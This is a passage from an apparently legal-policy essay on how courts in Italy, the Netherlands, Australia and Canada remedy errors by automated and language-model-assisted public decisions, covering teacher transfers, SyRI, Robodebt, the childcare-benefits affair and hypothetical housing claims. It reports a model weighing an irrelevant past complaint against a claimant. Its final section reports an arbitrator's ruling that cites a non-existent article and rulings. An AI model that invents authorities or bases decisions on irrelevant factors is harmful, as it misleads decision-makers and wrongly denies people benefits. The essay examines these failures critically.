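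The table doesn't count correct drafts that officials wrongly change. If they did this to one correct draft in a hundred, each of the last three rows would have about nine more wrong decisions. The table also treats all errors as equally easy to see. A quick read might catch nearly all the invented savings limits, which look odd to anyone who knows the law, but none of the missing letters.

A better model weakens the case for human review. Suppose the next version gets only 1 per cent of cases wrong. Even if nobody read its drafts, they would lead to 10 wrong decisions in 1,000 cases, compared with 50 from officials alone. Reviewers would probably also become less alert. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people looking for an object in cluttered pictures missed it 7 per cent of the time when half of the pictures contained it, and 30 per cent of the time when one in a hundred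 did. If officials spend 30 minutes on each file and catch half of the new model's errors, they catch five in 500 hours, or one every 100 hours, compared with about one every eight hours with the older model.

An authority might reasonably conclude that it should review fewer drafts more thoroughly, choosing those where the claimant disputes a fact or the model's answer changes from run to run. An Italian authority can't make that choice, because Article 14 of Law 132 requires a person to decide every claim. Supporters of the stronger reading would say they want a person to answer for the decision, whether or not that person is more accurate. That position is respectable, but they should defend it on grounds of responsibility, not as a way of catching errors.

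An authority such as a benefits agency could measure how often its officials catch errors by inserting known errors into some of its drafts. Airports test screeners similarly, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real luggage. If officials caught 30 out of 100 planted errors, the authority would know that its review was mostly a formality, and so would a court that ordered it to disclose the results. The system would have to stop each test draft automatically after the official signed it, so that no claimant received a deliberately wrong refusal.

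## Annulment of single decisions and of whole systems

If the official misses the mistake about the back pay and signs, Ines can ask a court to annul the refusal. A tenants' association could challenge the general act by which the authority adopted the software, as the French organisations are doing with the family-benefits score. It could also challenge the legislation that lets the authority use such software. Annulling the refusal helps only Ines, while annulling the general act stops the authority from using the system on anyone. If a court refuses to apply the legislation, the authority can't simply adopt a better version of the software. Wider rulings protect more people in future, but in the Italian and Dutch cases they often did little for people who already had a decision.

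### What the Italian teachers got

The Bari teachers challenged local acts: the decree that distributed the posts, the placements of November 2015, and their removal from the province's hiring list. TAR Lazio rejected their claim in December 2016. In August 2017, twenty months before the final judgment, the Consiglio di Stato issued an interim order telling the ministry to look again, without relying on "computer automatisms", for local posts that suited the teachers' experience and rank. The ministry did so, and by the 2018/19 school year they were teaching in upper-secondary schools.

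In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court found the procedure unlawful because nobody could understand the program, and added that the results appeared to breach the statute's rule on teachers' preferences. The court treated the ministry's own corrections as indirect confirmation, presumably because officials had found suitable local posts once they looked. It allowed the claim and confirmed the new placements, so the ministry only had to pay €6,000 in costs. These teachers got a different result, but it took nearly three years.

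The December 2019 case (8472/2019) came from Calabria and concerned the 2016 transfers. TAR Lazio had ruled for the teachers on two grounds. The algorithm was unknown, and the transfer rules, independently of the software, kept special-needs support teachers in their type of post for five years and so excluded them from ordinary posts. The Consiglio di Stato dismissed the ministry's appeal on both grounds. It noted that the Bari teachers had proved specific breaches of the law, whereas here the fault lay in the method itself. By then the ministry had carried out the lower court's ruling to the teachers' satisfaction. Four of them said they had obtained the transfers they wanted independently of that ruling and asked to leave the case, but the court refused. Judgment 881 of February 2020 also went against the ministry. Botto (2024), in *Decisone algoritmica, discrezionalità e sindacato del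 giudice amministrativo*, describes it as restating and clarifying the two earlier judgments.

The lower court was stricter about what the ministry could do next. In T.A.R. Lazio's *sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), issued seven weeks after the Bari judgment, the judges annulled acts of the same transfer procedure because, without stated reasons, neither the teacher nor, later, the judge can follow how the authority reached its result. According to Filodiritto's *Law and Policy of the Media in a Comparative Perspective*, this ruling treated algorithmic decisions as unlawful in themselves. TAR Lazio's judgment 10964 of September 2019 took the same approach. On that view, the ministry would have had to replace the program with officials. The December judgment left the teachers' victory in place but rejected the objection to algorithms as such, so the ministry could use a program again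 if it could explain it.

### Seven years later, in the labour courts

None of these judgments undid the 2016 transfers for everyone. That year, the ministry sent a teacher of law and economics to a school near Bari, although he had asked for Calabria. He sued in July 2021. In Tribunale di Bari's *Intelligenza artificiale ed onere probatorio, in materia di procedura di mobilità straordinaria* (2023), the labour court found the procedure unlawful because the ministry had not shown that the program worked according to lawful criteria. It ordered the ministry to place him in his first-choice area or, failing that, in another on his list. The judge adopted the reasoning of a court in Trani, which had ordered the ministry to move a teacher from Friuli, in the far north-east, to Puglia even if this meant exceeding the number of posts there.

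A labour court can therefore give a claimant the post itself, but this reasoning seems incomplete, because a procedure that nobody can explain may still have produced the right result, and other applicants may have had a better claim to a post in Calabria. The Trani court dealt with this through the burden of proof, noting that the ministry had not shown that the province had no free posts.

Italy's highest ordinary court, the Corte di cassazione, demanded more of claimants in January 2024. *Sui trasferimenti dei docenti della scuola pubblica* (Serra, 2024) describes the case of a teacher who had asked for a post in Sicily and got one in Tuscany. A judge in Palermo ruled in her favour, holding that the transfer rules wrongly favoured teachers from a 2012 competition, but she lost on appeal. The ministry had documented that only two teachers with lower scores had obtained the transfer, both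 to special-needs support posts, whereas she had applied for an ordinary post. The Corte di cassazione upheld the rules. It also held that a claimant must say which obligation the ministry breached, how the breach harmed her, and who benefited, at least as a category. The ministry must then prove that it complied.

A teacher can manage this if she can see a lower-ranked colleague in the post she wanted, because she has to allege the breach but not prove it. A teacher whose only complaint is that nobody can explain the program will now probably lose. The claimant in Bari might still have won, because he complained that teachers from a later phase had overtaken him.

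### One program, two kinds of court

In May 2023, TAR Lazio declined to decide whether the software that assigns substitute teachers was lawful (judgment 8384/2023). A teacher who disliked her placement had challenged a ministerial order and "the algorithm itself". *The Legal Qualification of Decision-Making Software in the Management of Employment Relationships* (Marongiu, 2023) reports that the court held that the ministry fills these posts as a private employer, so disputes belong in the ordinary courts. The court therefore did not annul the order or the software, and the teacher would have had to start again in an ordinary court.

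Which court hears a case depends largely on what the claimant asks for. Under a 2017 ruling of the Corte di cassazione, a teacher goes to the administrative court if she wants a general rule annulled and her own position corrected as a consequence, but to the ordinary court if she asks a judge to establish her own right to a place in the ranking. Marongiu points out that two court systems may therefore review the same algorithm and treat its effects differently, though the ordinary courts could be quicker and pay more attention to individual rights.

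Ordinary courts can still correct a rule that affects many people. Palumbo, in *GPS*, reports a judgment of the Corte di cassazione (18156/2026) on the online form for substitute posts. The court held that a teacher who doesn't list every available post gives up only the posts left out, and keeps the right to a chosen post that becomes available in a later round. The court formally decided one dispute, but if the ministry's software applies the opposite rule, the ministry will lose the next dispute too unless it changes the rule for everyone.

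### The end of the nitrogen programme

The Dutch nitrogen programme, which began in July 2015, worked like a budget. The government estimated how far cleaner farming would reduce nitrogen deposition on protected nature areas, and how far restoration work would strengthen those areas. It then allocated part of the expected improvement to farms and other businesses that wanted to expand. The AERIUS software calculated how much of this allocation each project would use. Projects below a threshold needed no permit, though some had to notify the authorities.

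The 2017 ruling on AERIUS was about disclosure, and the ministers could comply by publishing more. The programme failed under EU nature law, which allows an authority to approve a project only if it is certain that the project won't harm the protected area. In November 2018 the EU Court of Justice held that an authority may not count the benefits of future measures if those benefits are still uncertain when it makes its assessment (C-293/17). On 29 May 2019 the Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak concluded that the Dutch programme counted such benefits (ECLI:NL:RVS:2019:1603). It annulled the permits in the cases before it and held that authorities could no longer approve projects on the basis of the programme.

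The environmental groups therefore got the result they wanted for those farms. Authorities had to assess new projects without the programme's budget, and much building and farm expansion stalled. Permits that nobody had challenged in time remained valid, but businesses that had relied on the exemption were worse off. Thousands of them had notified their projects as the rules required, but now needed permits, which most still lacked years later.

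Authorities still use AERIUS, even though the programme has ended. The same court chose a much milder remedy when it faulted one of the assumptions behind the calculations in a 2021 case about extending the A15 motorway (ECLI:NL:RVS:2021:105). It held that the minister had not properly justified counting nitrogen from traffic only within five kilometres of the road, and gave the minister time to repair the decision. Judges may find it easier to strike down a whole scheme over its legal premise than over its software, because they need no expert to understand the premise.

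### SyRI

SyRI ("system risk indication") was a Dutch system for detecting benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Legislation in force from 2014 let municipalities and agencies ask the social affairs minister to link their data on the residents of an area, including their work, benefits, debts and housing. The software compared the linked data with a risk model and reported people who seemed worth investigating. The state kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. The state also did not automatically tell people that they had been reported.

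A group of civil society organisations and a trade union challenged the legislation in the civil courts. Dutch courts may not test an act of parliament against the constitution, but they must not apply it where it conflicts with a binding treaty provision. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:865). The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found that the use of SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. The parties disagreed about whether SyRI involved self-learning software, and the court could not settle this because the state had not disclosed the model. Nobody could check either whether the system selected people because they were poor or had a migration background, which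 was a real risk because authorities had used it in so-called problem districts.

The court declared the provisions on SyRI non-binding. The state had to stop using the system and decided not to appeal. It could still propose a new law with better safeguards, and in 2024 parliament passed a broader act on data sharing between authorities, which critics called "Super SyRI".

The judgment protected residents from future SyRI projects. It did not change anyone's benefit decision, because the case was not about one. It also gave no new procedure to people whom investigators had visited because of an earlier SyRI report, and who may never have learned that SyRI was the reason for the visit.

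### What a court would annul in a language model

The April 2019 judgment treated the teachers' software as an administrative act in its own right, which let the court review the software as a whole. Marongiu doubts that this approach works for machine learning. A traditional program expresses what its authors wanted to happen in each case. But a system that has learned from data is hard to call an expression of the authority's will, because it produces results that its makers did not choose and can't predict.

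That seems right about a model's weights, since a court could hardly annul numbers that an American company produced for customers worldwide. But the authority also decided to use the model for housing claims and wrote a standing prompt that applies to every claimant. Both express its will, and the prompt is close to the general rule that the Italian court had in mind. A judge could annul a prompt that contains a wrong rule, or annul the decision to adopt the model if the authority cannot explain or verify its results. The authority could continue with a corrected prompt after the first ruling, but after the second it would have to show that it had fixed the problem before using any model for housing claims.

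An authority that uses a language model might defend it in court better than the Dutch state defended SyRI. Nobody can read the model's weights, but the authority could disclose the prompt and the case logs and let outsiders test the model on old files. The court in The Hague mainly objected that nobody could verify what SyRI did, and tests can verify a good deal of what a language model does. If the authority has no logs or refuses access to the model, the SyRI reasoning applies almost unchanged.

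Either ruling leaves open what happens to past decisions. A Dutch claimant normally has six weeks to object, and an Italian claimant has 60 days to go to the administrative court. After that, a refusal usually stands even if a court later finds the system unlawful, as the unchallenged nitrogen permits did. The teacher in Bari could still sue after five years because he was claiming a right under his employment contract. An authority may choose to reopen old refusals, but it first has to identify which ones were wrong.

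### Ten thousand decisions

Suppose the authority decided 10,000 housing claims last year and got 300 wrong, and 500 of the claimants had back pay. These figures are invented.

If the rule-based system made the mistakes by counting back pay in the month it arrived, every wrong decision concerns a claimant whose average income is over €1,500 when counted by date of payment but not by date of earning. If the database records back pay separately, an official can query it for these claimants and have 300 names within minutes. The form Ines used had no field for back pay, so her authority would have to list everyone it had refused because of income and ask them whether they had received any. This would be slower but would still identify the right people.

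Now suppose that a language model decided the claims and made 300 errors with no common feature. A court appoints an expert, who draws 500 files at random and has experienced officials decide them afresh. They should find about 15 errors. If they find 15, the estimated error rate is 3 per cent, and the true rate plausibly lies between 1.8 and 4.9 per cent, or about 180 to 490 of the 10,000 decisions. A sample of 2,000 with the same share of errors would narrow this range to roughly 230 to 380. Even if the officials found no errors in 500 files, as many as 60 of the 10,000 decisions could plausibly be wrong.

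A sample can therefore establish that the system makes mistakes, roughly how often, and whether it does worse than officials did before. It leads to corrected decisions for 15 people, but it does not identify the other 285 who received wrong decisions and is of little use to them in court. A refused claimant outside the sample can prove only that about 3 per cent of decisions were wrong, and no court would annul her refusal on a 3 per cent chance of error.

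The errors may also be partly scattered. Suppose 150 of the 300 fall among the 500 claimants with back pay and the rest are spread over everyone else. The error rate is then 30 per cent for claimants with back pay and 1.6 per cent for the others. The expert's sample should contain about 25 files with back pay, of which seven or eight are wrong. Anyone reading those files would notice the pattern.

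| Cause of the 300 errors | Errors expected in a random 500 files | What the authority does next | Errors it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rule on back pay | 15, all with back pay | Queries the database | All 300 |
| Scattered | 15, hardly any with back pay | Rereads the other 9,500 files | 285 |
| Half linked to back pay | 15, about half with back pay | Rereads the other 475 files with back pay | About 143 |

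At 30 minutes per file, rereading all 9,500 files takes 4,750 hours, or nearly 17 hours for each error found. Rereading only the 475 files with back pay takes about 238 hours, or less than two hours per error. The table does not account for officials' own mistakes. If they wrongly changed one correct decision in a hundred, rereading all 9,500 files would create about 92 new errors. A complete review would also find wrong grants, which claimants rarely report, and could leave someone owing a year's supplement that they have already spent on rent.

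The authority could shorten the search by running every logged file through the model again, say 20 times each, and giving officials the files on which most runs contradict the original decision. This would find Ines, whose refusal was an unlucky draw from a model that grants her claim about three times in four. But it would miss mistakes that the model makes consistently. If the scanner had lost someone's letter, for example, the model would refuse the claim on every run.

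Italian law already provides some basis for requiring such checks in advance. In its April 2019 judgment, the Consiglio di Stato expected authorities to keep testing and updating their algorithms, particularly those that use deep learning. If an authority waits until a year after the decisions to check 500 files, most of the claimants will have missed the deadline to object. If it checks about 40 every month, it can warn people while they can still object, though it will need several months to estimate the error rate precisely.

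### Errors that share a prompt

Completely scattered errors are probably rare, since every claim goes through the same model with largely the same prompt. If the standing prompt tells the model to count money in the month it arrives, the model will make a similar mistake to the rule-based system's. But it may follow the instruction in only nine cases out of ten. Of 300 claimants whom the wrong instruction would harm, about 270 would then be wrongly refused, and the other 30 would get the right answer because the model did not follow the instruction. The authority can still search for people with back pay, but officials have to check each decision to see whether the claimant was wrongly refused.

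An authority can trace some errors as easily as it could trace a faulty rule, but only if it kept case logs as well as the decision letters. If the search tool retrieved last year's income limit for some claims, the authority can list every log that contains the outdated passage. If a faulty model update was in use for two weeks in May, it can list every claim decided with that version.

When Ines asked for her supplement to be backdated, the complaint on her record raised the chance of refusal from 25 to 70 per cent. Suppose 200 people with complaints on file made similar requests, and the same rates applied to all of them. The model would refuse about 140 of them, compared with about 50 if they had no complaints on file. At least 90 people would therefore be refused because they had once complained, but nobody could tell which of the 140 they were.

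A court doesn't have to tell them apart. If an irrelevant factor may well have influenced a decision, that is often enough to annul it, even if the claimant might have lost anyway. A court could annul the refusals of those among the 140 who sued, and the authority could reopen the rest. If the model then decided all 140 requests again without the contact history in the prompt, about 35 people (25 per cent) would lose again, this time after a lawful procedure. The other 105 would get a different result, even though no one had proved that a complaint caused any particular refusal.

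This works only if somebody already suspects that complaints affect the decisions. Without that suspicion, an expert could compare refusal rates for a hundred characteristics, from age to the file format of the payslips. At the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, about five would look suspicious by chance. The expert would have to test those five again on other files before telling a court that any of them matters.

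### Sending the case back to the same model

A court can sometimes settle a claim itself, so that the authority doesn't have to decide again. An Italian or Dutch court could do this for Ines's original claim, because the authority has no legal discretion over her income and she qualifies once the back pay is excluded from the calculation. But the request for backdating calls for judgement, so the court will normally annul that refusal and send the case back.

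If the authority then runs the same model on the same file, the annulment may achieve little. With the complaint still in the prompt, the chance of another refusal is again 70 per cent. If the authority has fixed the temperature and the random draw, it will get the old refusal word for word. An authority that reruns the model without correcting the error would be disregarding the judgment, but it might do so in good faith if nobody had discovered that the complaint was the cause.

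The authority could put the court's reasoning into the prompt, which should work well when the court has named a clear mistake. In the earlier test on Ines's original claim, such an instruction raised the number of grants from 31 to 39 in 40 runs. That is a good result for a single claimant. But at that rate, if the authority sent all 300 victims of the back-pay mistake through the model with the new instruction, the model would still refuse seven or eight of them again, while corrected code would get all 300 right.

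Running the model several times and following the majority makes its usual answer more likely to be the final decision, whether that answer is right or wrong. In Ines's original claim, 15 runs reduce the chance of a wrong refusal from 22.5 per cent to about 1 per cent. In the backdating case, they raise it from 70 to about 95 per cent.

Repeated runs also allow an authority to choose its answer. If each run has a 22.5 per cent chance of refusing the claim, an official who asks for ten drafts has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one refusal, with reasons. An official who resents losing in court could keep asking until a refusal appears, and the letter would look like any other. A court can guard against this by ordering the authority to keep all the drafts it generates for the new decision and disclose them if the claimant sues again.

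The interim order in the Bari case suggests a simpler solution. The court told the ministry to reconsider without relying on the computer, and the teachers got suitable posts. Similarly, French law bars an authority that reconsiders a fully automated decision from relying exclusively on the algorithm. A court that sends back a language model's refusal could require an official to decide from the original documents and write down the outcome before seeing any draft. At 50 minutes per claim, officials would need 250 hours to decide 300 cases this way and more than 8,000 hours to decide all 10,000. Such an order is therefore realistic only when the authority can narrow down which decisions may be wrong.

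## Refunds and compensation after mass error

When a court sets a decision aside, the person affected does not always get back the money the state took under it, let alone compensation for a lost flat or a year of worry. After mass errors in benefits, the Australian and Dutch governments had to repay and compensate very large numbers of people. They paid most of the money under ministers' promises, negotiated settlements or legislation, and very little under a judgment after a trial.

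### Half a year's wages, spread over a year

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The law based each fortnight's benefit on the recipient's income in that fortnight, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment approving the first class-action settlement, explained that the system divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The parties called this income averaging.

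Leah is a hypothetical cleaner who earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until the end of June. Under simplified rules, her benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100.

| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnights | 13 | 13 |
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
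| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$100 |

Leah reported her income honestly and received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging her income produces an apparent overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850. Averaging would have been accurate if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, but many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

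The system first sent people a letter asking them to confirm or correct the tax office's figures. If they did not supply enough evidence, it assumed that the averaged income was right. Many struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years before. Automation let the department apply arithmetic that anyone could have done by hand to hundreds of thousands of people. According to Murphy, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking their tax refunds. The government continued despite some 29 tribunal decisions up to May 2017 that rejected averaging as proof of a debt.

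### A concession in one case

Deanna Amato, a client of Victoria Legal Aid, challenged a debt of about A$2,500 (The Guardian, *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge*, 2019). The department had spread her income for the 2012 financial year over 26 fortnights. The government conceded by letter a week before the hearing, The Canberra Times reported in *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*. It accepted that the debt, the 10 per cent penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful. It also agreed to pay her A$92 in interest, according to Victoria Legal Aid.

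On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court declared the demand invalid, because the information before the decision-maker could not establish a debt of that amount. Both sides had agreed to the declaration, so the judge did not have to resolve any argument about averaging, and the order covered only Amato's debt. But the government would have struggled to defend the same calculation against anyone else.

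### Refunds first, then interest

The law firm Gordon Legal started a class action eight days before the *Amato* orders, and it came to cover about 648,000 people. In May 2020, a minister announced that the government would refund everything it had collected on averaged debts. When the parties settled on the first day of the trial in November 2020, the government had returned about A$708 million of the A$751 million it had collected. No court had ordered the refunds, though Murphy thought it reasonable to infer that the approaching trial had influenced the decision to pay them.

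The remaining dispute was therefore mostly about interest. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. It also consented to a declaration that a debt was invalid if it rested solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned a steady income. When Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, about 394,000 people were due a share. Each share depended on how much money the government had taken from the person and how long it had kept it. After A$8.4 million in legal costs, the average share was at most about A$260.

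To decide whether the deal was fair, Murphy assessed how each claim would probably have done at trial, but stressed that he was not deciding any of them. The strongest was unjust enrichment, which requires the state to return money that it gained at someone's expense and has no just reason to keep. The government argued that some people had owed the money anyway. Murphy thought this defence would probably fail, because the government could still prove any genuine debt through the normal procedure.

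The negligence claim looked much weaker. The claimants had to show that the department owed them a duty of care, and Australian courts had repeatedly refused to recognise such a duty in social security cases because the legislation already lets people appeal. They also wanted damages for distress short of psychiatric illness, which the law might not allow.

Roughly 202,000 people received nothing. Most had sent in payslips or bank statements after a Robodebt letter, and the department had used these to calculate their debts correctly. Their lawyers argued that the unlawful system had tainted the new debts, but Murphy thought this claim would probably fail too.

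### The Royal Commission and a second settlement

In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known that the system was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, obtained more than 958,000 government documents and found more evidence. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, quoted its main findings. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the social services department had warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In early 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal to Cabinet said that no new legislation would be needed, did not mention averaging, and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

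The robodebt royal commission had no power to find anyone liable, but its report stated that "elements of the tort of misfeasance in public office appear to exist", according to The Conversation's *Victims now know they were right about robodebt all along*. An official commits this tort by knowingly or recklessly acting beyond their powers, while knowing that this will probably hurt someone or not caring whether it does. An anti-corruption inquiry later found that a former deputy secretary had corruptly misled the ombudsman. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reported that the inquiry did not refer its findings to prosecutors, partly because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

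Holmes reluctantly advised against a general compensation scheme. *Governments of Australia, consider this your debt notice* (Australian Unemployed Worker's Union, 2023) reproduces passages in which she reasoned that Robodebt had harmed people in too many different ways for one set of criteria, and that examining every case would cost an astronomical amount. She preferred that the money go towards higher benefits.

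In September 2024 two class members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, used the new documents to seek permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. The government settled again in 2025, for up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier A$112 million. Of the new sum, A$475 million is for compensation, up to A$60 million for running the scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs.

Beach approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. He set aside the 2021 orders because both sides consented, so no court has ruled that the first approval was wrong. He also let the claimants add misfeasance to their case so that the settlement could cover it, but no court has tried that claim. In his view, the case for misfeasance was stronger from 2017, when the scheme's problems were apparent.

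The new scheme meets Holmes's objection about differing harms by offering a choice between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. People from whom the government collected an averaged debt can take A$1,750 without proving any further loss, unless a correct calculation showed that they owed at least as much as was collected. People who did owe that much, and people who never paid their averaged debt, can take A$1,000 if they prove some loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and no cap on aggravated damages. Close relatives of people whose deaths Robodebt contributed to can also claim if they became psychiatrically ill as a result. The scheme still pays nothing to people who never had an averaged debt.

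Unlike in 2021, people had to register, and the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave 6 March 2026 as the deadline. About 116,000 had registered when Beach considered their objections, and he accepted late forms. In September, AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* put the number at about 125,000, less than a third of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts. If they received the whole fund, less the litigation funder's A$35 million commission, they would get about A$3,500 each on average. Any money left over goes back to the government.

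Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028. The funder has since appealed over its share (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026), and the outcome is not known. In September, parliament passed a law to stop the payments from reducing people's benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

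After seven years of litigation, judges had decided surprisingly little against the government's opposition.

| Question | The government's response | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Can averaged tax data alone prove a debt? | Conceded that it cannot | Made declarations by consent |
| Must the state return the money? | Promised refunds but denied a legal duty | Approved a settlement that made the promise enforceable |
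| Does it owe interest? | Disputed it, then settled | Held no trial |
| Was it negligent? | Denied it, then settled | Held no trial |
| Did officials knowingly break the law? | Denied it in 2020, settled in 2025 | Held no trial |
| Did Robodebt letters taint correctly calculated debts? | Denied it and paid nothing | Held no trial |

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €10,000, a parent with receipts for only €11,500 had to repay all €10,000. If the authority had reduced the benefit in proportion to the missing €500, she would have owed about €417.

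The Afdeling bestuursrechtspraak upheld this all-or-nothing approach for years. It abandoned the approach on 23 October 2019 (ECLI:NL:RVS:2019:3535 and 3536). It held that the law allowed a benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and that the authority had to consider whether full recovery was disproportionate. In a review of its case law two years later, the court acknowledged that it had applied the strict approach for too long.

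Software helped determine who was harmed. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to select applications for officials to check, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this discriminatory. But officials also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents without needing a model, because they suspected the agency that had arranged the childcare.

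The Dutch parents' debts were so large mostly because the law was strict. If the authority had used a fair risk model, or none, it would have pursued different parents, but a missing €500 would still have cost them €10,000. If the rule had been proportionate, the risk model would still have singled out foreigners, but many of them would have owed only a few hundred euros. In Robodebt, the fault was mostly in the automated formula, which ignored the actual fortnightly income that Australian legislation required it to use.

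Australian and Dutch law also treat old decisions differently. Murphy considered that an Australian debt decision made without legal power is void from the start, so people could reclaim their money even if they had not appealed in time. A Dutch civil court must normally assume that a decision is lawful if the person did not challenge it in time, or challenged it and lost. Many parents had lost under the old case law, so they needed help from the government and parliament.

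In December 2020 the Dutch government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim of the childcare benefits scandal, and it resigned over the scandal a few weeks later. A statute in force since November 2022 gave the payments a legal basis. It also provides for debt relief, payments to the children, and more money for parents who lost more than €30,000. The flat sum spared parents from having to prove their exact loss, but officials still had to establish who was a victim. Nearly 70,000 people applied, and by 2025 officials had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Parents waited years for a full assessment, and thousands went to court because officials had missed their deadlines. The expected cost rose from an early estimate of about €500 million to more than €5 billion.

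### Money withheld and money taken

Ines would have trouble bringing a claim like the one in Robodebt. When a language model wrongly refuses her housing supplement, the authority takes no money from her, so it has nothing to give back as unjust enrichment. About 52,000 people in the Robodebt class were in a similar position. They had debts calculated from averaged income but had paid nothing, and the 2021 settlement gave them no money.

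If a court annuls the refusal, the authority should pay Ines the supplement it owes her. If she also lost her flat because she couldn't pay the rent, she needs damages for that loss, and she has to prove that the refusal was unlawful, that it caused the loss, and how large the loss was. Dutch and French courts generally award nothing for an unlawful decision if the authority would have reached the same result lawfully. Ines can show that a lawful decision would have granted her original claim, because she qualified for the supplement. This is harder to show for her backdating request, where an old complaint counted against her in the model's decision, because an official who had never seen the complaint might also have refused.

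The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 (C-300/21) that a breach of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation only if it caused them damage, though the damage need not be serious. An authority that used a model to make decisions without the required safeguards would therefore owe no compensation under the GDPR to anyone the breach did not harm.

### A common question for a class

A language-model system that reclaims money is closer to Robodebt. In a hypothetical case, one reads bank statements and tax records and issues 10,000 demands for €1,000 each. Everyone pays, but in 300 cases the person owed nothing.

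An Australian class action needs only seven people whose claims arise from similar circumstances and share at least one substantial question of law or fact. Robodebt easily met this test and, more importantly, answering the shared question resolved much of the case. Once the government admitted that averaged data alone could not prove a debt, people could establish that their debts were invalid without showing what they had really earned. Most payments could then be calculated with a simple interest formula. Even so, the lawyers realised only in mid-2020 that the class contained several groups with different claims, and officials had to inspect some records by hand to sort people into them.

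A faulty prompt used in every case could play the same part as the formula. If it told the model to spread annual income evenly over the year, one disclosed document would prove the unlawful instruction for the whole class. Each person would still have to show that the model had followed the instruction, but the amount of the debt might be enough evidence. If the authority had demanded exactly A$5,850 from Leah, an expert could reproduce that figure by averaging and would struggle to explain it any other way. This check works for calculations, but not for a judgement such as whether someone had a good excuse for applying late.

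If the prompt correctly describes the law and the 300 errors have no common cause, using the same model and instructions to issue all 10,000 demands doesn't make any of them unlawful. The obvious shared question is whether the authority was careless to use a model that made so many mistakes. That carelessness would be the basis of a negligence claim, which Murphy thought weak even against Robodebt.

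The class would have a more useful argument if the demands lacked a legal basis. If no law allowed software to issue them and no official had considered them, all 10,000 might be invalid, whether or not the model had made a mistake. The authority could argue that 9,700 people had owed the money anyway. On Murphy's reasoning, it would have to establish those debts properly before it could keep the payments. Reviewing all 10,000 files at 30 minutes each would take 5,000 hours, but it would uncover most of the 300 errors without the victims having to find them first. The other 9,700 people might gain only some interest, or nothing. The authority could defeat the argument by pointing to a statute that authorised the system or by showing that an official had genuinely decided each case.

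A flat payment is a poor substitute for finding the errors. The A$1,750 payments are reasonable because the government unlawfully took money from everyone entitled to them. In the invented case, 300 of the 10,000 class members lost €1,000 each. Dividing the €300,000 total equally would pay everyone €30, leaving each victim €970 short and giving €291,000 to people who had lost nothing.

Claimants could also allege misfeasance, but they would need evidence of what particular officials knew. Written legal warnings supplied much of that evidence in Robodebt. With a language model, the evidence might be a test report, read and ignored by managers, showing that 3 per cent of demands were wrong. A court might still hesitate to call the managers reckless if officials working without the model had made more mistakes. A report showing that the model repeatedly demanded money on a ground the law does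 not recognise would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the authority kept using the same prompt afterwards.

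## Rulings on decisions that a language model helped to write

The courts in the teachers' and Robodebt cases dealt with formulas and rule-based software. Since then, a few judges have considered decisions or policies in which an arbitrator or official used, or was suspected of using, a language model. None of the cases discussed here concerned a benefit claim like Ines's, but they show how a person can discover that a model was used and how much that discovery helps in court.

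### An arbitrator's invented authorities

Centre de Santé Osman houses adults who need care, under contract with a health authority in Montreal. It claimed about C$1.2 million for a period in which it had places available but was not paid. The authority refused for the last time in November 2021. Under a national agreement, the company had 90 days to send a formal notice of disagreement, but the association that represents it did not send one until August 2024. The dispute went to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the two sides choose together, in this case from a list of ten names. After a half-day hearing in July 2025, he dismissed the claim as too late.

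The arbitrator cited one scholarly article and four rulings to support his reasoning. When the claimants' lawyers looked them up, nobody could find the article, and the reference numbers of three court rulings led to unrelated cases. The fourth ruling was supposedly an arbitration award that had accepted a 30-day limit in a contract. SOQUIJ, a Quebec legal publisher, confirmed that it did not exist either. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in a statute.

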